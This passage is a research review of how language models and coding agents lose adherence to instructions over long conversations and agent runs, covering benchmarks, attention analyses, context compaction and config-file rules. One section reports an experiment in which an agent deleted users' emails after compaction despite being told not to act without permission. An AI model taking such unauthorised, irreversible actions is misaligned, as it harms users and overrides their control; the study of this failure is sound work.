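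The short range of turns and the supplied replies seem the most likely reasons for COMPLEXIF's null result. Xu and colleagues note that much longer conversations may behave differently, and they cite SEQUOR as evidence. A direct test would be to run the same SEQUOR conversations twice, once with each model's own replies and once with supplied replies that follow the constraint. If accuracy still fell over 50 turns with the supplied replies, the model's own earlier mistakes could not fully explain the drop.

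## Why adherence falls within a conversation

In SEQUOR's Single regime, the user gives only one constraint in the whole conversation, so a growing list of instructions can't explain the 26-point fall in accuracy over fifty turns. In many other conversations the list does grow, which makes it hard to tell how much of a fall comes from the other proposed causes: the model's own earlier mistakes, forgetting, and a shrinking share of attention for the rules.

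### More constraints in force

On COMPLEXIF's program-checked tasks, Xu and colleagues found that models passed about a third of the tasks with one constraint but only an eighth of those with three. The average share of individual constraints they satisfied was no lower with three constraints than with one. It was 33.4% in tasks with one constraint, 40.1% with two and 37.6% with three. The tasks on tone and persona showed the same pattern over a wider range. Models passed 75.7% of the tasks with one to three requirements and 28.3% of those with 15 to 20, although they satisfied between 84% and 93% of the individual requirements regardless of how many a task had.

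Models passed about 3 percentage points more of the two-constraint tasks, and 6 points more of the three-constraint tasks, than they would have if failures on each constraint were independent. Xu and colleagues attribute this to tasks in which every constraint is hard to follow, so that several failures occur in the same reply.

The flat rate per constraint suggests that constraints don't become harder when combined. But COMPLEXIF may understate interference, because its solvability filter probably removed many tasks whose constraints interfere badly with each other. The tasks with three constraints also have different topics from those with one.

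Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, avoided the second problem by changing only the number of instructions for each task. They took 216 writing tasks from IFEval and made ten versions of each, with one to ten compatible instructions that programs can check. A second benchmark adds one to six style rules to each of 500 Python programming problems. All ten models they tested, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, became less likely to follow every instruction as the number grew, though the share of individual instructions followed declined much less. In the programming tasks, the share of programs that passed their functional tests stayed fairly stable even as the models broke more of the style rules.

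Harada and colleagues then tried to predict the loss from the number of instructions alone. One of the three methods they tried is a logistic regression, whose usual form is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·n

where p is the chance that a reply follows all n instructions, and a and b are constants fitted to the results of one language model. A negative b means that each added instruction lowers the odds of success by the same proportion. This model predicted performance on new combinations of instructions with an error of about 10%. When fitted to prompts with up to nine instructions, it predicted accuracy at ten with an average error of 3 percentage points. About 500 sample replies were enough for the writing tasks and 300 for the programming tasks.

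Predicting the loss accurately from the number of instructions doesn't show why it occurs, since compounding and interference both grow with that number. All of these tests also use a single turn. But they suggest a useful control for benchmarks such as Multi-IF, which is to give the model all the instructions from a three-turn conversation in one message and compare the result with its score at turn 3. Both cases would have the same number of instructions, so that number couldn't explain any difference.

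The measured decline also depends on how replies are checked. Harada and colleagues compared their checking programs with GPT-4o as a judge. With five instructions, the programs passed 57.4% of replies and GPT-4o passed 81.5%. With more instructions, the programs passed 21.3% and GPT-4o passed 65.7%, so relying on GPT-4o alone would have missed much of the decline. SysBench also uses GPT-4o as its judge, but the effect is probably smaller there because its checklists average fewer than three entries and many of its rules need no counting.

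### Three constraints over fifty turns

SEQUOR's regimes combine the number of constraints with the length of the conversation. The table shows how far accuracy fell from turn 1 to turn 50, in percentage points. In the Replace and Add versions shown, the user changes the constraints every ten turns.

| Regime | Average of 11 models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GPT-oss-120B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
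| Single | 26.1 | 10.5 | 35.5 | 40.0 |
| Tuples | 37.5 | 24.4 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Add | 65.4 | 40.0 | 59.5 | 78.5 |
| Replace | 22.7 | 11.5 | 45.5 | 19.0 |
| Everything | 27.2 | 9.0 | 41.0 | 30.5 |

Compounding can explain most of why accuracy falls further in Tuples and Add than in Single, even if having several constraints doesn't make a model's adherence to each one decay faster. Suppose accuracy in Single starts at 85% and falls by 26 points to 59%. If three constraints each decline this way and fail independently, accuracy in Tuples would fall from 0.85³ to 0.59³, or from 61% to 21%. This fall of 41 points is close to the 37.5 measured. In Add, the user starts with one constraint and ends with three, so accuracy would fall from 85% to 21%, or by 64 points, and the measured fall was 65.4. The results for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also fit. If it started at 90% in Single, the same calculation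 predicts falls of 23 points in Tuples and 40 in Add, compared with 24.4 and 40.0 in the table.

The calculation is rough because it assumes starting levels, averages over very different models, and treats the later constraints in Add as if they applied from the start. Still, it shows that the decline already present in Single can explain most of the falls in Tuples and Add.

Canaverde and colleagues found that Tuples had the lowest accuracy of all the regimes for the first ten turns, but Add fell below it as soon as the third constraint arrived, at turn 11 when the user added constraints every five turns and at turn 21 when the user added them every ten. The number of constraints can't explain this gap, because both regimes have three in force from then on. Age can't explain it either, because two of the three constraints in Add are newer than those in Tuples.

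Canaverde and colleagues suggest that models have trouble retaining the earlier constraints or combining them with the new one. The wording may contribute, since the user introduces the new constraint "in addition to the previous constraints" without repeating them. The conversation history may also contribute, since all three constraints apply from turn 1 in Tuples, while the third arrives only after 10 or 20 replies in Add. Per-turn accuracy can't separate these explanations because it doesn't show which constraint the model broke. If the model mostly broke the oldest one, retention would be the more likely problem.

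### A fresh constraint late in the conversation

In the Replace regime, the user cancels the current constraint, for example by writing "Forget all constraints provided earlier", and gives a new one. Average accuracy then returns to about its turn-1 level, even at turn 41, so a long conversation doesn't by itself prevent models from following a new instruction.

The recovery also makes it less likely that SEQUOR's later questions are simply harder. All the regimes use the same questions, and models can do about as well on those at turns 11, 21, 31 and 41 as on the one at turn 1.

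After a replacement, however, accuracy often declines faster than it did after turn 1. In the ten-turn version, the constraint in force at turn 50 was introduced at turn 41. Accuracy had recovered at turn 41, so most of the 22.7-point fall must have occurred over the last nine turns. Accuracy in Single fell only slightly more, over 49 turns.

The old replies may be part of the reason. Suppose the furniture shop's customer asks the assistant to reply in Dutch, then cancels this after ten replies and asks for rhymes. The cancellation is enough to change the next reply, but the model may return to unrhymed Dutch as the conversation continues. The ten old replies and the cancelled instruction are still in the history, and both could affect what the model writes. SEQUOR's judge checks only the constraint in force, so the scores don't distinguish between a model that has gone back to an old constraint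 and one that has started ignoring constraints altogether.

Replace also helps show whether GPT-oss-120B lost points in Single because its long conversations pushed the constraint out of its context window. In Replace, its conversations average 62,000 tokens and the current constraint is never more than nine turns old, yet the model still lost 45.5 points, so truncation can hardly explain that loss. Canaverde and colleagues make a similar point about the Everything regime, where the constraints in force are at most 15 turns old and the models still lost 27.2 points on average.

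The three Gemma 3 models behaved differently. Gemma 3 27B lost 40 points in Single but only 19 in Replace, so a fresh instruction restored much of what it had lost. Repeating the rules every few turns might help a developer using a model like this, but Replace doesn't test that directly, because the user gives a new constraint rather than repeating the old one.

### The model's own earlier mistakes

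To test whether a model's earlier mistakes lead to later ones, Qin and colleagues replaced its earlier replies in SysBench with the reference replies and measured how much the share of fully correct replies changed at each turn. Turn 1 has no earlier replies to replace, so any change there is random variation, and they used its size as a measure of uncertainty.

Correct earlier replies improved adherence overall, but more clearly in the dependent sessions than in the parallel ones, where the changes were about as large as the random variation at turn 1. Among the models shown, ERNIE-4 gained the most. It also had the largest gap between turn 1 and the later turns in the main test, as would be expected if its own mistakes caused much of the decline.

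The result is harder to interpret because the reference replies in a dependent session also provide correct content for later questions to build on, which makes those questions easier whatever the rules are. The parallel sessions isolate the effect of example replies better, and there Qin and colleagues found no clear effect. But there are only 144 of these sessions, and the change at turn 1, a single random draw, may be a poor estimate of the noise, so a benefit of a few points could easily go unnoticed.

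The experiment also removes the model's mistakes and adds good examples at the same time. A model might do better after five reference replies than after five correct replies of its own, since the reference replies show how a careful annotator would apply the rules. VerIFY, by Robinette and colleagues, provides stronger evidence that earlier replies matter, because it compares histories that all follow an instruction with histories that all break it. A real history usually falls between these extremes, with a few lapses among many correct replies, and neither benchmark shows how much one lapse raises the chance of another.

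The low correction ratios in Multi-IF are indirect evidence that mistakes persist. Even o1-preview and o1-mini, which had the highest ratios, corrected only about a quarter of their earlier failures. Multi-IF attributes their lead to the hidden reasoning they produce before answering.

The low correction rate doesn't show that the first mistake caused the second. A model that can't count words will miss a word limit at turn 1 and again at turn 2, even if someone corrects its first reply. One could test for this by correcting the reply at turn 1 and running turn 2 again. If the model still broke the instruction about as often, the instruction would be too hard for it. If it followed the instruction much more often, the faulty reply would be the more likely cause.

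### Forgetting

He et al. introduced their forgetting ratio to find out whether accuracy falls because single-turn errors compound or because following more instructions over more turns is harder.

The ratio was generally lower for the stronger models, including o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the two larger Llama 3.1 models. Within the Llama 3.1 family, it fell as size increased from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. The Gemini 1.5 models had the highest ratios. He and colleagues found that refusals of harmless requests were part of the reason, but not the main one.

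Stronger models may have lower forgetting ratios because they remember instructions better, but the same pattern would appear without any forgetting. If a model's failure rate is constant and its failures are independent from turn to turn, its forgetting ratio equals its failure rate, so stronger models would have lower ratios because they fail less often.

"Forgetting" is also an imprecise word for these failures. A model may break an earlier ban on commas because the user's new request makes commas hard to avoid. A direct test would be to ask the model, after a failure, which rules it is supposed to follow. If it listed the ban correctly, it could still access the instruction but had failed to apply it. Asking in a separate copy of the conversation would avoid reminding the model of its rules in the original.

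Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have failed the COMPLEXIF poem over the words "sea" and "Sea-light" because it applied a rule incorrectly. The rule came from turn 3, and the model followed an older rule from turn 1. It also got two of the three links between sentences right, so it had clearly taken the broken rule into account. This is only one example, but it agrees with the finding by Xu and colleagues that models satisfied old constraints about as often as new ones over four to ten turns.

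### Attention to the system message

Language models use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier text. For each new token, every attention head (one of many parallel units in each layer) gives a weight to each token so far, and the weights add up to 1. The total weight on the system message is its share of attention.

The share of attention that goes to the system message tends to fall as a conversation grows, because the message becomes a smaller part of the text. If a head spread its attention evenly, a system message of 300 tokens would get 50% of it in a text of 600 tokens and 10% in a text of 3,000. Real heads don't spread their attention evenly, but a falling share is still to be expected, so the important question is whether it makes the model break the system message's rules.

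Qin and colleagues measured the share of attention given to the system message in three open models, GLM-4-9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2-72B, averaging over all heads and layers. The share fell over the five turns, and it fell faster in the dependent sessions, where the unbroken-run rates generally also fall faster. They also found that Llama 3.1 8B's share was smaller than GLM-4-9B's during the first three turns and larger afterwards. Its unbroken-run rate was likewise lower at first and higher later.

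The evidence for the strong correlation that Qin and colleagues report is thin. The change of order in the unbroken-run rates appears only in the dependent sessions. At turn 4, it is based on 32 unbroken sessions for Llama 3.1 8B and 28 for GLM-4-9B. In the parallel sessions, Llama 3.1 8B was slightly ahead at turn 1 and fell behind only at turn 2. The unbroken-run rate at turn 4 also depends on the three earlier replies, so it is poorly suited to comparison with attention at turn 4. And an average over all heads may reveal little about the ones that matter for a particular rule.

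In another experiment, Qin and colleagues presented the text of the system message as a user message, and the share of attention it received hardly changed. They conclude that these models don't strictly distinguish the two kinds of message when generating a reply, and that following a system message depends more on the training data. This is some evidence that results for standing instructions in user messages, such as SEQUOR's, also apply to system messages. However, the experiment compared attention, not adherence. A model could give the text equal attention under both labels and still follow it more strictly under one, especially when the user asks for something it forbids.

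Kenneth Li and colleagues had earlier reported that models follow a system message less reliably as a dialogue grows, and that attention to it declines at the same time. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), they also propose a remedy called split-softmax, which raises the system message's share without retraining the model. Let π be the share before the change and α_i the weight on token i. For a chosen k between 0 and 1, the new weights are

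α′_i = (π^k / π) × α_i for tokens in the system message

α′_i = ((1 − π^k) / (1 − π)) × α_i for all other tokens

The system message's new share is π^k, and the weights still add up to 1. Setting k = 1 changes nothing, and a smaller k makes the intervention stronger. The table shows the effect of k = 0.5.

| Share before | Share after | System-message weights multiplied by | Other weights multiplied by |
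|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 1.41 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 32% | 3.16 | 0.76 |
| 2% | 14% | 7.07 | 0.88 |

As the share falls over the conversation, the method multiplies it by a larger factor. This takes weight away from the other tokens, including those in the user's current question, so a very small k could make the model follow its rules but answer the question badly.

Changing attention directly is a better test of cause than observing that attention and adherence fall together. Kenneth Li and colleagues write that scaling attention this way seems to be effective. But it could work without correcting the original cause, since extra attention to the rules would probably improve adherence even if bad examples in the history caused the decline.

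Indirect evidence from newer benchmarks suggests that attention lost to length isn't the whole explanation. In VerIFY, adherence after the same number of turns depends heavily on whether the earlier replies followed the instruction, even though the instruction is equally far back. In COMPLEXIF, the opening constraint has more text after it in a ten-turn conversation than in a four-turn one, but Xu and colleagues found no drop in adherence. Neither benchmark measures attention, so the shares of attention may not have changed as expected. A model may also not need to attend to the original rule when its recent replies show how to follow it. Earlier replies would then help preserve the rule if they ended with "Glad to help" and weaken it if they didn't.

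### Reasoning before the reply

If models break rules because they fail to consult or combine them, reasoning before the reply should help. Xu and colleagues tested this on COMPLEXIF's program-checked tasks by running two Qwen3.5 models with and without thinking, and GPT-OSS 120B at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Setting | Tasks passed | Average tokens per reply, including reasoning |
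|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | Thinking off, then on | 16.0%, then 28.0% | About 700, then 5,300 to 6,100 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Thinking off, then on | 22.3%, then 37.6% | About 700, then 5,300 to 6,100 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Low, medium, high effort | 12.7%, 16.5%, 23.1% | 767, 1,217, 4,088 |

Thinking added 12 and 15 points to the two Qwen3.5 models, while increasing model size from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters added only about 7. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model plan a reply around its constraints and check them before answering.

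The comparison for the Qwen3.5 models doesn't fully isolate the effect of thinking, because Xu and colleagues used the recommended sampling settings for each mode, which set a higher temperature when thinking was on. They did this because at temperature 0 with thinking on, Qwen3.5 9B fell into repetition and used up its whole token budget on 907 of the 1,245 tasks, compared with 2.1% of tasks under the recommended settings. For GPT-OSS 120B, they kept the temperature the same and changed only the reasoning effort, and its score still rose at each level.

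Xu and colleagues don't report the gains separately for old and new constraints, so the gains don't show that reasoning helps a model keep following an instruction over time. Checking a draft for a misplaced keyword, for example, would help just as much if the instruction had arrived in the last message.

Reasoning doesn't seem to prevent adherence from falling in conversations scored at every turn. GPT-OSS 120B always reasons before it replies, yet it lost 35.5 points in SEQUOR's Single regime, while the non-thinking version of Qwen3-235B lost 16. In Multi-IF, o1-preview lost 17 points between turns 1 and 3, slightly more than Llama 3.1 405B, which had no hidden reasoning. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparisons can't isolate the effect of reasoning. A better test would run the same SEQUOR conversations on one model with thinking on and off. If thinking raised accuracy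 by the same amount at turns 1 and 50, it would help the model satisfy constraints but wouldn't slow the decline.

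## Why a few turns may miss decay over hundreds of steps

Suppose the furniture shop's assistant takes 300 steps to sort out a damaged delivery before it replies to the customer. SysBench would have tested the same model over five turns. If adherence falls slowly, the model could look steady in the short test and still break its rules for much of the long run. How much the short test misses depends on how the decline continues and on whether long runs have causes of failure that don't arise within five turns.

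### Drift too slow to measure

SysBench has 500 sessions, so the pass rate at each turn comes from 500 replies. If the true rate is p and there are m sessions, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / m)

The standard error is about 1.9 percentage points for the 76.4% that Qin and colleagues measured for GPT-4o. If we treat the replies as independent, the standard error on the difference between two turns is about 2.7 points. Suppose the true rate falls by 0.2 points per turn. It would fall by only 0.8 points between turns 1 and 5, which is too little to detect. If the decline continued in a straight line, the rate would fall by another 60 points over 300 further steps.

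Adding sessions is an expensive way to find such a drift. The 0.8-point difference would reach the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors only with about 22,000 sessions. Longer conversations work much better. If one fits a straight line to the pass rates over T turns, the standard error of its slope is

√(12p(1 − p) / (m·T(T² − 1)))

This gives 0.6 points per turn for 500 sessions of five turns, three times the assumed drift, and 0.03 points per turn for 200 conversations of 50 turns, the size of one SEQUOR regime. The SEQUOR regime would have four times as many replies to score but would measure the slope about twenty times as precisely.

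An agent can also stop following an instruction suddenly. Suppose it has a 0.2% chance at each step of dropping the instruction for good. After n steps, the share of runs that have dropped it is 1 − 0.998ⁿ.

| Steps | Runs that have dropped the instruction |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1% |
| 50 | 10% |
| 300 | 45% |
| 500 | 63% |

In SysBench, 1% would be five sessions out of 500. An agent that slipped at 0.2% of steps but recovered each time would also break the rule at least once in 63% of 500-step runs. But it would still have a 99.8% chance of following the rule at step 500, whereas only 37% of the runs in the table would still be following it. This difference matters more for a closing phrase than for a rule against deleting files, where one slip can do all the damage.

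These calculations treat an agent's step like a turn in a chat, so their results could be too high or too low. A turn in SEQUOR adds about 800 tokens. A step that reads a 20,000-token log adds as much text as about 25 such turns, while a step that checks whether a file exists adds almost nothing.

### Curves that agree for five turns

Even an exact measurement of the first five turns would not settle what happens at step 300. Here are three possible curves for adherence A, in percent, at step t:

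- **Linear:** A = 90 − 0.2(t − 1)
- **Levelling off:** A = 80 + 10e^(−(t − 1)/50)
- **Late threshold:** A = 20 + 70 / (1 + e^((t − 200)/10))

| Step | Linear | Levelling off | Late threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| 5 | 89.2 | 89.2 | 90.0 |
| 50 | 80.2 | 83.8 | 90.0 |
| 150 | 60.2 | 80.5 | 89.5 |
| 200 | 50.2 | 80.2 | 55.0 |
| 300 | 30.2 | 80.0 | 20.0 |

At step 5 the curves lie within 0.8 points of each other, and at step 300 they are up to 60 points apart. Fifty turns would also be too few, because the third curve is still flat at that point and looks the best of the three.

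There is some evidence that thresholds occur in practice. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on four synthetic tasks with 2 to 32 steps. In 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, success fitted a geometric curve best, as it would if every step had the same chance of success. The other eight had a threshold. In one task, the agent follows a hidden chain of links, inspecting one node at a time. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with two or four steps, 87% of the time with eight, and 13% of the time with sixteen. If its success rate per step had stayed the same as in the eight-step runs, it would have succeeded 76% of the time with sixteen. The study measured whether agents reached the right answer, not whether they kept to a rule, so it shows only that an agent can succeed every time on a short task and still usually fail on one four times as long.

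Mittal projects 42% success over eight steps and 24% over a hundred from a mean success rate of 0.61 per step. But 0.61⁸ is about 2%, and 0.61¹⁰⁰ is practically zero. Averaging separate curves for strong and weak models might give figures like Mittal's, because the strong models would account for nearly all the success on long tasks. In that case, the mean rate alone cannot predict the result.

The 63% in the earlier table has the same weakness. Suppose half of the instructions are never dropped and the other half each have a 0.4% chance of being dropped at each step. The average is still 0.2% and the loss after five steps is still 1%, but the loss after 500 steps is 43%, not 63%.

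### Compaction

Agents have an obvious source of late thresholds, because their software rewrites the context when it fills up. Usually it replaces the older part with a summary, which developers call compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied this in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Its default method works as follows:

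1. After each of the model's messages, the software compares the number of tokens in the context with a limit. Agent software typically sets this at 90% to 95% of the context window.
2. Once the run reaches the limit, the software asks the model to summarise its work so far. The request tells the model to include constraints and preferences that should persist.
3. The software starts a fresh context with the system message, the summary and an instruction to continue.
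4. The model carries on from there. At the next compaction, it writes a new summary from a text that begins with the old one.

In the third step, the software copies the system message word for word, so the shop's ban on quoting prices would remain. A rule from the customer, such as "ask me before you book anything", would remain only if the summary repeated it. Compaction may help the model follow the system message, since it removes most of the text between the rules and the next action.

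Salle and colleagues measured the losses on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program that it can run but whose code it can't read. The first user message states three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Once a summary leaves out a rule, later summaries have no source for it.

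Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. These differences may explain part of the rise in omissions between the first summary and the thirtieth, because only runs with many compactions contribute to the later averages. With the lowest limit, 160,000 tokens, the two GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run. If most of the late summaries came from these two models, the average would rise even if no model got worse.

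Losses were smaller in real sessions. In 44 coding sessions between people and agents, Salle and colleagues found 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, and the next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can rediscover a required feature by rereading its own files, but "don't touch the payment module" may exist only in the conversation. Compaction can therefore remove rules without lowering the task score. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each did about as well on the tasks when the software compacted early as when it compacted late.

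Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, report far heavier losses. They added hand-written rules to histories of about 100,000 tokens, and the methods they tested kept an average of only 17% of the rules. Most of the models that wrote the summaries were small and open, which probably explains part of the difference. Many of the histories were also separate conversations joined together, so an early rule could look like a leftover from another task. But the joins can't be the whole explanation, because retention was just as poor in histories from a single research task.

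Retention depended heavily on the length of the history. In one set of agent histories, it was about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the histories grew, while the summaries stayed about the same length. A benchmark that triggered compaction after five short turns would therefore still miss most of this loss.

A missing rule doesn't always lead to a violation. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues had an agent based on GPT-oss-120B review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards, a scripted message told it to continue, without authorising any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. These included 28 of the 75 sessions in which the summary had dropped the instruction (37%) and two of the 25 in which the summary had kept it (8%).

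The comparison has no group in which the agent kept its full history and received the message to continue, so the message itself may have caused some deletions. When the user restated the rule after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, possibly because the summary sometimes described the task as deleting emails rather than suggesting deletions.

These losses differ from the fading attention discussed earlier. *Governance Decay* (2026), a paper on safety rules in long agent runs, separates rules that compaction deletes from rules that remain in the context but lose influence as it grows. For the second kind, it cites Gamage (2026), who found that prohibitions weaken as a conversation gets longer. A developer can tell the two apart by checking whether the rule was still in the context when the model broke it. If it wasn't, better attention would not have helped.

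### Cutting off the oldest text

Some software discards the oldest text instead of summarising it. When Wang and colleagues kept only the five most recent turns, almost none of the rules in the first message survived.

SEQUOR's sliding window can apparently remove the turn-1 constraint too, as Canaverde and colleagues mention no exception for the first message.

Based on the published mean and standard deviation of conversation length, and assuming a roughly normal distribution, about a quarter of GPT-oss-120B's conversations would exceed a 128,000-token window by turn 50. Truncation could account for at most about 25 of the 35.5 points the model lost. GPT-oss-20B's conversations were shorter, and only 1% or 2% of them would exceed the same window, yet it lost 34.5 points. These token counts exclude the models' reasoning, which would take up more room if the software kept it. Even so, truncation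 looks like a minor cause of the decline in SEQUOR as a whole. In an agent run of several hundred thousand tokens, however, truncation would always remove the first message unless the software protected it.

### Tool output and rules that wait

Most of the text in an agent's context may be logs, files and search results, rather than questions and answers like those in SEQUOR.

*AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang et al., 2026) tested how well models use such material, with histories of 32,000 to 4 million tokens. Each history records a simulated agent searching for a hidden item in a puzzle, using tools and getting feedback on each guess. The tested model then answers questions about the history. One version has hundreds of rounds with short tool results, and the other has fewer rounds with long results.

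Models had more trouble tracking the feedback when there were many rounds, and more trouble finding details in the tool results when each result was long. The difficulty therefore depends on more than the number of tokens. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined sharply beyond 256,000 tokens, while Grok 4.1 still scored above 50 out of 100 at 2 million. These results concern recall, and a model that can find a rule when asked may still fail to apply it unprompted.

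Another difference is how long a rule can go unused. In SysBench's session 231, the rule about answering in English went unused for four turns before it applied. The shop's assistant might have to ask before booking a collection, but not reach its first booking until step 240. VerIFY showed that earlier replies that follow a rule help the model to keep following it, but a rule that hasn't yet applied leaves no examples, good or bad, so the net effect is hard to predict. Compaction makes a long wait riskier. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task, and a rule about bookings may seem irrelevant while the agent is still reading delivery records.

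### Why short tests can also overstate the problem

Rules come up more often in SysBench than in most work, because Qin and colleagues wrote the user messages to test the system message, often by contradicting it. Many of an agent's 300 steps may give it no chance to break a particular rule. If the agent follows a rule 99% of the time when it applies, and the rule applies three times, the agent has a 97% chance of finishing the run without a violation. If the rule applied at every step, the chance would be 5%. How often a rule applies is therefore a better basis for forecasting violations than the number of steps.

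The unbroken-run rate is especially unsuitable for extrapolation. If a model kept GPT-4o's 76.4% per-turn success rate, it would complete 50 turns without a failure about once in 700,000 attempts. The calculation is correct for 50 more turns of the same kind, but the unbroken-run rate gives a missing closing phrase the same weight as a leaked price and ignores any recovery.

Agents can recover, for example when a file they reread contains the rule. Suppose an agent has a 0.2% chance per step of ceasing to follow an instruction, as before, but a 2% chance per step of resuming once it has stopped. The share of runs following the instruction then levels off at

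0.02 / (0.002 + 0.02) = 91%

Without recovery, it would be 37% after 500 steps. A five-turn test could not distinguish the two cases. How often real agents recover is uncertain. Mittal found that they rarely recovered after a first error, but in those tasks a mistake usually spoiled the steps that followed, and breaking most standing instructions does not have that effect.

The software can also restate rules. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any standing instruction into a separate list, which the software added after every summary. The list captured 90–95% of the rules. In a test with two possible answers, one of which followed the rule, compliance rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to 93–96%. Agents sometimes restate rules themselves as they work. In coding runs with rules taken from real GitHub issues, the last five turns alone still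 contained 17.5% of the rules for this reason.

Recovery and reminders help most when a violation is easy to fix. An assistant that forgets its closing phrase at step 100 and resumes it at step 150 has done little harm. But if an assistant deletes the customer's emails at step 100, following the rule again at step 150 does not restore them.

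## Measuring adherence during long agent runs

While handling a damaged delivery, the furniture shop's assistant might fail the task by booking the collection for the wrong address, lose a fact such as the order number it looked up 40 steps earlier, or break an instruction not to quote prices by including one in an email. A benchmark that checks only the result would give full marks to an assistant that books the right collection but also quotes the price. Several studies that seem to show agents losing their instructions actually measure failed tasks or lost facts.

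### One rule checked at every function

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code start each run by reading a configuration file that contains developers' rules for the project. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested one such rule, which told the agent to begin every new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`. A program checked each function. This test is the nearest equivalent for agents to SEQUOR's Single regime, because one simple rule applies repeatedly. Without the configuration file, the agents wrote the comment in none of 1,669 functions, so they don't produce it by chance.

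The study covers 1,650 runs, each started by a single user message. The median run had 14 steps (McMillan calls them "agent turns"), and the longest had 81. In the main set of 1,150 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on five tasks in a small web application and followed the rule in about 63% of functions.

McMillan designed the experiment to find out whether the layout of the configuration files matters.

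| What varied | Versions | Functions that followed the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250, 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Place of the rule in a 250-line file | Top, quarter, middle, three quarters, bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | One, two, four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting rule in another file | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

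None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For length and contradiction, a Bayesian analysis also favoured no effect. The evidence for no effect is weaker for the rule's place and the number of files. The largest observed differences are about 6 percentage points, and McMillan gives a margin of error of 5.9 points, so real differences of 10 points remain possible. McMillan, however, concludes that effects larger than the margin of error are ruled out.

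A function's position in the run seemed to matter more. McMillan noticed this pattern during the analysis and had not planned to test it, so it needs replication. With each later position, the odds of following the rule (the chance of following it divided by the chance of breaking it) fell by 5.6% on average. At that rate, an agent that followed the rule 80% of the time at first would follow it about 63% of the time 15 positions later.

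The average hides large differences between the three tasks that involve many functions.

| Task | Average functions per run | Functions that followed the rule | Change in odds per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a login system | 16.0 | 72.7% | +0.5%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Rework an existing sidebar | 17.5 | 45.1% | −4.5% |
| Build an analytics dashboard | 15.0 | 71.3% | −16.9% |

The decline also depended on the type of file. In the dashboard task, adherence in component files, which hold reusable parts of a page, fell from 98% at positions 1 to 3 to 66% at positions 4 to 15 and 14% at positions 16 to 23. In the sidebar task it fell from 66% to 35% and then 24%. In the login task it fell from 90% to 55% but recovered to 84%. Adherence in page and layout files stayed high throughout.

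This makes it unlikely that the agent lost the rule altogether, since adherence should then have fallen in page files as well. Perhaps the agent copied the components it had just written, including the missing comment, much as earlier replies influenced later ones in VerIFY. The later components could also differ from the earlier ones, because the agent chooses the order in which it writes them. Assigning the same functions in a random order would separate the effect of position from the effect of the function being written.

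Claude acknowledged the instruction in 112 of the 1,150 runs, but still left the required comment out of 28% of the functions in those runs, compared with 37% in the other runs. An agent's ability to state a rule is therefore a poor guide to whether the agent will follow it.

At least one function lacked the comment in 756 runs. At most 82 of these were runs of the two short tasks, which usually produce a single function, because only 82 functions from those tasks lacked it. So the agent left out the comment somewhere in at least 674 of the 690 longer runs, or 98%. A developer who needs the comment in every function could hardly rely on the agent.

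The first omission typically came at position 4, and the agents still followed the rule in 55% of functions after it. McMillan notes that early omissions might mean the agent never properly adopted the rule, while later ones could reflect gradual drift. A single average slope combines the two.

Tests of the finished code would not have revealed these violations. After accounting for the task, McMillan found no clear relationship between following the rule and passing the project's tests, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

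The decline also appeared with another model and another codebase. With the same configuration, the odds of following the rule fell by 4.0% per position for Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 2.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, and by 6.6% for Sonnet on a larger application. Overall, Opus 4.6 followed the rule in 54.9% of functions, compared with 67.7% for Sonnet. The newer Opus 4.7 followed it in 82.0%, but its higher score may not be due to the model alone. It ran in a later version of Claude Code that turns thinking on by default, and the analysis leaves out some runs in which it asked a question instead of writing code.

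The longest of these runs had fewer than 100 steps. A test over several hundred steps would need a rule that keeps applying, work that stays similar from start to finish, and a record of whether the rule was still in the context at each step.

### Instructions from several sources

Real agents have more than one rule to follow. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OCTOBENCH*, built 217 coding tasks whose instructions come from up to seven sources:

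- the system message
- reminders that the software inserts during the run
- the user's messages
- project files like those in McMillan's study
- skill files, which describe how to carry out a particular procedure
- saved notes from earlier work
- the definitions of the agent's tools

Annotators wrote 72 of the tasks by hand and used a model to expand the set. The agents run in one of three coding programs: Claude Code, Kilo or Droid.

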